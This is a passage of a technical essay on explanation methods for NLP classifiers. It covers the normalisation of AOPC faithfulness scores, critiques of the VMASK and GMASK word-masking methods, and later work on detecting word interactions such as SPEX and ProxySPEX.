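Both explanations are perfect, but the second scores higher because $f_2$ depends mostly on one input. No ordering of the inputs could give $f_1$ a score above 0.75. The highest possible AOPC also differs between real classifiers. On short Yelp reviews, it averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the RoBERTa model and poor for the BERT model.

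Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score by the lowest and highest values that any ordering of the words can produce for that model and text:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}.$$

For $f_1$ the limits are 0.50 and 0.75, and for $f_2$ they are 0.35 and 0.90, so both perfect explanations now score 1. Finding the exact limits requires trying every ordering of the words, and twelve words have 479 million orderings. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use a beam search, which builds orderings one word at a time and keeps only the most promising few at each step. With a beam size of five, a text of 100 words took about a minute on BERT.

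They then checked how much the rescaling changes rankings, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. These are the correlations between rankings by AOPC and by normalised AOPC:

| Dataset | Ranking of models | Ranking of explanation methods |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
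| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| SNLI (pairs of sentences) | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.90 |

Normalisation changes the ranking of models more than the ranking of methods on every dataset. Comparisons of several methods on a single model, like those in the GMASK experiments, are therefore fairly safe. The model rankings hold up better than the paper's warnings suggest, at least on the three sentiment datasets, and the very low figure for AG News comes from only three models. (A related score, which removes the least important words first, is less stable, with model correlations of 0.43 to 0.72 on the sentiment datasets.)

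The high correlations give only limited support to VMASK's results, however. Edin and colleagues removed every word of each text, and suspect that the many irrelevant words in long texts hide the differences between models. Chen and Ji removed only five words, so their scores don't include all those irrelevant words. Many of their gains are also so small that a slight difference in limits could reverse them. Edin and colleagues recommend normalising even when two models differ only in the random numbers that started their training, and VMASK changes a model much more than that.

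### What a higher score could mean

A good reply to this objection is that VMASK is supposed to make a classifier rely on fewer words, which in the linear example means turning a model like $f_1$ into one like $f_2$. If AOPC rises because the classifier now depends on a few decisive words, the higher score reflects a real change in the classifier, and it is the change Chen and Ji wanted. A short list of words also explains such a classifier more completely than it explains one that relies on the whole text.

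Edin and colleagues agree that relying on fewer inputs can be desirable, but argue that researchers should measure it separately, with entropy. Treating each input's share of the total attribution as a probability gives an entropy of 1.28 nats for $f_1$ and 0.80 for $f_2$, so $f_2$ is more concentrated. Researchers can then use normalised AOPC to check whether the explanation is accurate. Chen and Ji report neither measure for their classifiers.

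Without them, a rise in AOPC could have at least three causes. The VMASK classifier may depend on fewer words, LIME may describe it more accurately, or the classifier may be more confident. A probability that starts at 0.99 can fall further than one that starts at 0.80, even if both classifiers use the same words in the same way. Chen and Ji would welcome either of the first two, but the third would have nothing to do with interpretability.

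The 39 higher scores thus show that deleting the top five words usually affects a VMASK classifier more than its base model, but not that explanations of the VMASK classifier are more faithful. To test that, someone would need to calculate the limits for both versions of each classifier, which the beam search makes feasible for short texts such as those in SST-2.

### Later tests of the explanations

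Later AOPC results for VMASK also compare different models, so the same objection applies to them. Ge and colleagues used LIME to compare E-VarM with VMASK on ten datasets, removing one, five or nine words. E-VarM scored higher in 28 of the 30 comparisons, for example 21.04 to 14.09 on QNLI with five words removed. They did not include BERT without masks, so their results can't show whether VMASK improved on it.

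*Improving Interpretability via Explicit Word Interaction Graph Layer* does include base models, and its results contradict those of the 2020 paper. For RoBERTa and DistilBERT, VMASK has a lower AOPC than the base model in 19 of 24 comparisons. Three of the five higher scores are doubtful because the base scores they are compared with, 35.89 once and 13.08 twice, may be copying errors. They are identical to the 2020 paper's scores for BERT with LIME on the same datasets. If the 39 higher scores are evidence for VMASK, these 19 lower ones are evidence against it, at least for newer relatives of BERT.

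Yan and colleagues instead had three raters with computer science degrees score explanations of 100 texts from 1 to 5. For how well its explanations let the raters predict the label, VMASK averaged 4.13, against 3.89 for HAN, an older network that weights words and sentences, and 4.37 for HINT, Yan and colleagues' own model. The raters agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Their scores suggest that people can use VMASK's highlighted words. But the raters saw no explanations of a base model, so we can't tell from the scores whether training with masks made the words more useful.

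## How GMASK explains predictions on sentence pairs

A model that compares two sentences often relies on words from both to make its prediction. The GMASK paper's main example comes from natural language inference, where a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The first sentence is "a man playing an electric guitar on stage", the second is "a man playing banjo on the floor", and the model correctly predicts "contradiction". Neither "guitar" nor "banjo" is a contradiction on its own, so a good explanation should connect them.

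Scoring each word separately ranks "man", "banjo", "guitar" and "a" highest. Chen and colleagues object that "man" and "a" look irrelevant and that the list doesn't show which words belong together. GMASK sorts the words into groups and learns how important each group is. In this example, it puts "electric", "guitar" and "banjo" in the two most important of four groups, and "man" and "a" in the other two.

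### The cost of scoring word pairs

Two words *interact* if their joint effect on the prediction differs from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the model's probability of "contradiction" is 0.9 for the full text and falls to 0.3 when either "guitar" or "banjo" is missing, or both. The interaction is then

$$p(\text{both}) - p(\text{guitar only}) - p(\text{banjo only}) + p(\text{neither}) = 0.9 - 0.3 - 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.$$

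If each word instead contributed 0.3 separately, the probabilities would be 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, and the interaction would be zero.

The two example sentences have eight and seven words, which makes 56 pairs with one word from each. The number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length, and the number of larger sets grows even faster. For example, 15 words form 455 sets of three and 1,365 sets of four. Chen and colleagues therefore avoid scoring pairs. For $n$ words and $t$ groups, GMASK learns only $nt + t$ probabilities, or 44 for ten words and four groups.

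But this count leaves out most of the work, which is running the model. GMASK runs it on 100 to 1,000 randomly masked copies of the text and trains for up to 100 rounds. Measuring all 56 interactions with the formula above would take only 72 runs: one for each pair, one for each word and one for the full text. For sentences this short, scoring every pair would take less computation than GMASK. The argument that GMASK saves computation is stronger for long texts and for interactions among three or more words. Chen and colleagues did not test a pairwise method, so their results don't show what GMASK gains or loses by avoiding one.

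### Sorting words into groups

GMASK first discards most of the words in the sentence pair. A simpler method, IMASK, learns a separate mask for each word, and GMASK keeps only the ten words with the highest keep-probabilities. Chen and colleagues added this filter to speed up training, but it prevents GMASK from recovering an important word that IMASK has missed.

The number of groups, $t$, equals the number of surviving words in whichever sentence has fewer. If six words survive in one sentence and four in the other, there are four groups. Each word has a probability $\phi$ of belonging to each group, and each group has a probability $\psi$ of being the one the model receives. All these probabilities start at $1/t$, so no word or group is favored at first.

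GMASK makes a masked copy by randomly assigning each word to a group and then randomly choosing one group to keep. If "guitar", "banjo" and "stage" are in the chosen group, the model receives those three words and blanks everywhere else. The Gumbel-softmax trick, also used in VMASK, makes these random choices trainable.

Training adjusts the probabilities to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{ce}(y, \tilde{y}) \;-\; \gamma_1 \big( H(\bar\phi_1) + H(\bar\phi_2) \big) \;+\; \gamma_2 H(\psi).$$

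The cross-entropy $\mathcal{L}_{ce}$ is small when the model's output $\tilde{y}$ on the masked copy agrees with its original prediction $y$. For each sentence, $\bar\phi$ is the average of its words' group probabilities. The entropy $H$ of $\bar\phi$ is highest when the sentence's words are spread evenly over the groups, so subtracting it discourages GMASK from putting all the words in one group. The entropy of $\psi$ is added, which concentrates the importance on one or a few groups.

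Chen and colleagues set $\gamma_1$ to 10 and $\gamma_2$ to 1, so the even-spread term counts heavily in the loss. Dividing one sentence 60 to 40 between two groups, instead of evenly, adds 0.2 to the loss, and dividing it 80 to 20 adds 1.9. Raising the model's probability for its original prediction from 0.5 to 1 lowers the loss by only 0.69.

After training, each word's score is the probability that it would be kept:

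$$\theta = \sum_{\iota=1}^{t} \phi(\iota)\, \psi(\iota).$$

If two groups have $\psi = (0.9, 0.1)$ and "guitar" belongs to them with probabilities (0.8, 0.2), its score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the probabilities for "man" are (0.2, 0.8), its score is 0.26.

### Results on four datasets

Chen and colleagues used GMASK to explain predictions from two models, BERT and the decomposable attention model. BERT has about 109 million parameters. The decomposable attention model has 11 million and matches words in one sentence with related words in the other. They tested both models on e-SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, and on three paraphrase datasets (Quora, QQP and MRPC), where the model decides whether two texts mean the same thing. Quora and QQP both contain questions from the website Quora, so they are not fully independent tests. MRPC has longer sentences, averaging 22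 words, compared with 10 to 12 in the other datasets.

The competitors were LIME, L2X, IBA and IMASK used alone. Besides AOPC and post-hoc accuracy, Chen and colleagues calculated a *degradation score*, which checks the bottom of the ranking as well as the top. They remove words in two orders, most important first and least important first, and track the probability of the predicted class. They rescale this probability so that the full text counts as 1 and a completely blank text as 0:

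$$S(x_\rho) = \frac{p(y \mid x_\rho) - p(y \mid x_o)}{p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_o)},$$

where $x_\rho$ is the text with $\rho$ percent of its words removed and $x_o$ is the blank text. The degradation score is the average gap between the two curves. Suppose the probability is 0.90 for the full text and 0.50 for the blank one. If removing the more important half of the words leaves 0.55, and removing the less important half leaves 0.85, the rescaled values are 0.125 and 0.875. The gap at that point is 0.75. A higher score is better.

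The table compares GMASK with the best of the four competitors in each test.

| Model and dataset | AOPC: GMASK | AOPC: best competitor | Degradation: GMASK | Degradation: best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, e-SNLI | 0.361 | 0.354 (IBA) | 0.620 | 0.502 (LIME) |
| Attention, Quora | 0.142 | 0.140 (IMASK) | 0.178 | 0.152 (IMASK) |
| Attention, QQP | 0.095 | 0.104 (IBA) | 0.238 | 0.214 (IMASK) |
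| Attention, MRPC | 0.091 | 0.109 (IBA) | 2.790 | 2.775 (IBA) |
| BERT, e-SNLI | 0.319 | 0.310 (L2X) | 0.576 | 0.369 (IMASK) |
| BERT, Quora | 0.309 | 0.232 (IMASK) | 0.726 | 0.303 (IMASK) |
| BERT, QQP | 0.181 | 0.144 (IBA) | 0.707 | 0.176 (IBA) |
| BERT, MRPC | 0.200 | 0.130 (IMASK) | 0.533 | 0.251 (IMASK) |

GMASK leads in six of the eight AOPC comparisons and in all eight degradation scores. Its lead is large for BERT on the paraphrase datasets and mostly small for the attention model. These comparisons are more reliable than VMASK's because they are made within a single model, where Edin and colleagues found that AOPC ranks explanation methods fairly reliably. The post-hoc accuracy results also favor GMASK. On every dataset except MRPC, BERT reproduces about 80% of its predictions from GMASK's top four words alone.

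Chen and colleagues conclude from the AOPC results that BERT tends to rely on correlations between words, but GMASK's longer search may be a simpler explanation. Computing AOPC involves removing up to ten words, and GMASK ranks the ten words that IMASK selected, so by the last step both methods should have removed nearly the same words. GMASK's advantage over IMASK must therefore come almost entirely from ranking those words better. Either grouping the words or searching longer could improve the ranking. GMASK takes about 43 seconds to explain one BERT prediction, while IMASK takes less than one second. Running IMASK again on the ten selected words, for as long as GMASK runs, would show whether grouping or the longer search is responsible.

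GMASK's extra running time also matters to users. For BERT, LIME needs 13 to 14 seconds per example and IBA about three. L2X needs only 0.02 seconds once its explaining network is trained. GMASK compares better on the smaller attention model, where it takes about 11 seconds and LIME about 20.

### The attention model's results on MRPC

On MRPC, every explanation method has extremely high post-hoc accuracy for the attention model. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model's low accuracy of 68.30%. They reason that any random words could lead the model to a wrong prediction, which would match its original wrong prediction.

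Low accuracy alone can't explain the high agreement, because post-hoc accuracy compares the model's prediction from the selected words with its original prediction. The original prediction was wrong for only about 32% of the pairs. If the selected words always led to a wrong prediction, the two predictions would match for only that 32%.

About two thirds of MRPC's pairs are paraphrases, so a model that nearly always answered "paraphrase" would be right about two thirds of the time, which is close to the attention model's accuracy. It would also nearly always give the same answer whichever words it received.

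The degradation scores support this interpretation. They can't exceed 1 while both curves stay between the values for the full and the blank text, yet the scores for this model on MRPC range from 1.367 to 2.790. Scores that high are likely if the model is almost as confident about a blank text as about the full one, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. With probabilities of 0.70 for the full text and 0.68 for the blank one, a difference of 0.05 between the two removal orders becomes a gap of 2.5 after the division. Counting how often the model predicts each class would show whether the interpretation is correct.

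If the model does ignore most of its input, its MRPC results are of little use for judging any explanation method. Leaving them out slightly helps GMASK, which would then lead in six of seven AOPC comparisons and all seven degradation scores.

### Whether the groups show correlated words

Chen and colleagues describe GMASK as detecting correlated words "implicitly". The loss does not measure correlation or interaction. It favours a group that reproduces the prediction, and words can do that together without interacting. In the earlier example, keeping "guitar" and "banjo" gives a probability of 0.9 whether their interaction is 0.6 or zero, so the loss favours putting them in the top group equally in both cases. A shared group suggests that keeping the words together is enough for the prediction, but not that the model connects them.

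The requirement to spread words evenly also affects which words score highly. If a sentence's words are spread perfectly evenly, their average score is exactly $1/t$, whatever the model does:

$$\bar\theta = \sum_{\iota=1}^{t} \bar\phi(\iota)\, \psi(\iota) = \frac{1}{t} \sum_{\iota=1}^{t} \psi(\iota) = \frac{1}{t}.$$

The scores for "guitar" (0.74) and "man" (0.26) average 0.5, as the formula requires for two groups. If the model ignored the second sentence completely, its predictions would not move "banjo" or "floor" from their starting probabilities. Both would score 0.5 and outrank "man", even though the model uses "man" and ignores them. GMASK's tendency to choose words from both sentences is therefore partly built into the method, and is weak evidence that the model uses both.

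Models sometimes seem to rely mainly on one sentence. Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023), in *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, collected 7,071 inference and fact-checking examples in which people had marked related phrases across the two texts. In "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking", for instance, "women" and "men" form one pair and "running" and "walking" another. They removed these pairs from the inputs of six models related to BERT, and compared this with removing one marked phrase and a random phrase from the other text. For single words and short phrases, removing the relevant human-marked pairs had a larger effect in every category except entailment in the inference data, where the matching phrase in the other sentence seems to have made little difference.

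The tests of GMASK measure only how well it orders the words, so they can't show whether its groups are right. AOPC can even miss a real interaction. If "guitar" and "banjo" are both necessary, removing "guitar" lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, and removing "banjo" next changes nothing, so a ranking with "guitar" first and "a" second would score just as well over those two steps. Post-hoc accuracy is higher when both words are kept, but it would also be higher if they contributed separately.

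The final output also loses the groups, because the code that Chen and colleagues published saves each explanation as a list of words in order of importance. This ranking can't show whether a prediction depends on two words together or whether either would be enough alone, as "clever" or "brilliant" might be in "a clever, brilliant film".

Chen and colleagues' second example has similar limits. BERT correctly labels "why are vikings portrayed wearing horned helmets?" and "why did vikings have horns on their helmets?" as paraphrases, and only GMASK places both "horned" and "horns" among its top four words. IBA and IMASK each include a question mark, a choice Chen and colleagues call untrustworthy. "Horned" and "horns" are a more plausible explanation, but BERT could still be using the question mark.

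### Later work on word interactions

Hanjie Chen returned to word interactions in *Improving Interpretability via Explicit Word Interaction Graph Layer*, this time by changing the classifier, as VMASK does. The layer learns the probability that each pair of words in the vocabulary interacts, so "refreshingly" can change the embedding of "different" when both appear in a text. With LIME, classifiers with this layer had a higher AOPC than both the base and VMASK versions in 20 of 24 comparisons. However, these comparisons are between different models, and Edin and colleagues list the paper among those whose findings they question. The paper tests only single texts and leaves sentence pairs to future work.

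Ray Choudhury and colleagues reuse GMASK's AOPC and post-hoc accuracy measures but object that its groups can combine words from anywhere in the text that may not make sense together. Their alternative uses the model's attention weights to connect whole phrases across the two texts. These phrases reproduced the model's predictions better than random phrases did, but removing them had less effect than removing the random ones.

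Testing an interaction method directly requires a model whose true interactions are known. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) created such models by training small networks to perfect accuracy on artificial languages. In one language, a string is valid only if its first two symbols are identical, so a perfect model must compare them. Jumelet and Zuidema then checked how highly seven methods ranked that interaction, on a scale where 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is chance.

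The results are relevant to how GMASK blanks out words, although it was not among the seven methods. When the methods replaced missing symbols with zeros, as GMASK does, they scored between 0.30 and 0.83. When they used symbols from other valid strings instead, four of the five methods that need a replacement scored 1. The fifth, Archipelago, is the most similar to GMASK because it sorts inputs into groups and measures the effect of keeping only one group. It scored 0.24 with these replacements and reached 1 only with symbols from invalid strings. These results may not apply to ordinary language, because on a RoBERTa model that judges whether English sentences are grammatical, replacing words with zeros gave some of the best matches to grammatical structure.

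Researchers who study text similarity have found ways to score word pairs directly. Search engines often turn each text into a single embedding and compare two texts by multiplying their embeddings. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, point out that scores for individual words can't explain this product, because each word's effect depends on the other text. One method they review, integrated Jacobians, scores every pair of words across the two texts. In its exact version, which requires some retraining of the model, the scores add up to the predicted similarity. The number of backward passes depends on the size of the embedding, not the number of word pairs. Opitz and colleagues warn, however, that no existing method is guaranteed to be faithful, and they recommend treating different methods as independent evidence.

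*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" separate positive scores and don't show that the two work as a pair. For large language models, the main difficulty is the length of the input. Earlier interaction methods could handle about 20 words or other inputs, and SPEX can handle about 1,000. It relies on the observation that only a few interactions have much effect on a model's output, and chooses masks that let it identify those few without trying every combination.

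SPEX still needs about 20,000 model runs to find interactions among up to five of 100 inputs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this about tenfold with *ProxySPEX*. They found that when a set of words interacts strongly, the smaller sets within it usually do too. Decision trees learn this pattern well, so ProxySPEX trains them to imitate the language model on masked texts, then extracts the interactions from the trees.

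Both papers also test the interactions themselves by masking random words and measuring how well the explanation predicts the model's output. On film reviews of 256 to 512 words, explanations built from single words stopped improving with more model runs, while those from ProxySPEX kept improving. This is better evidence of real interactions than a higher AOPC, because an explanation that grouped the wrong words would predict the outputs badly.
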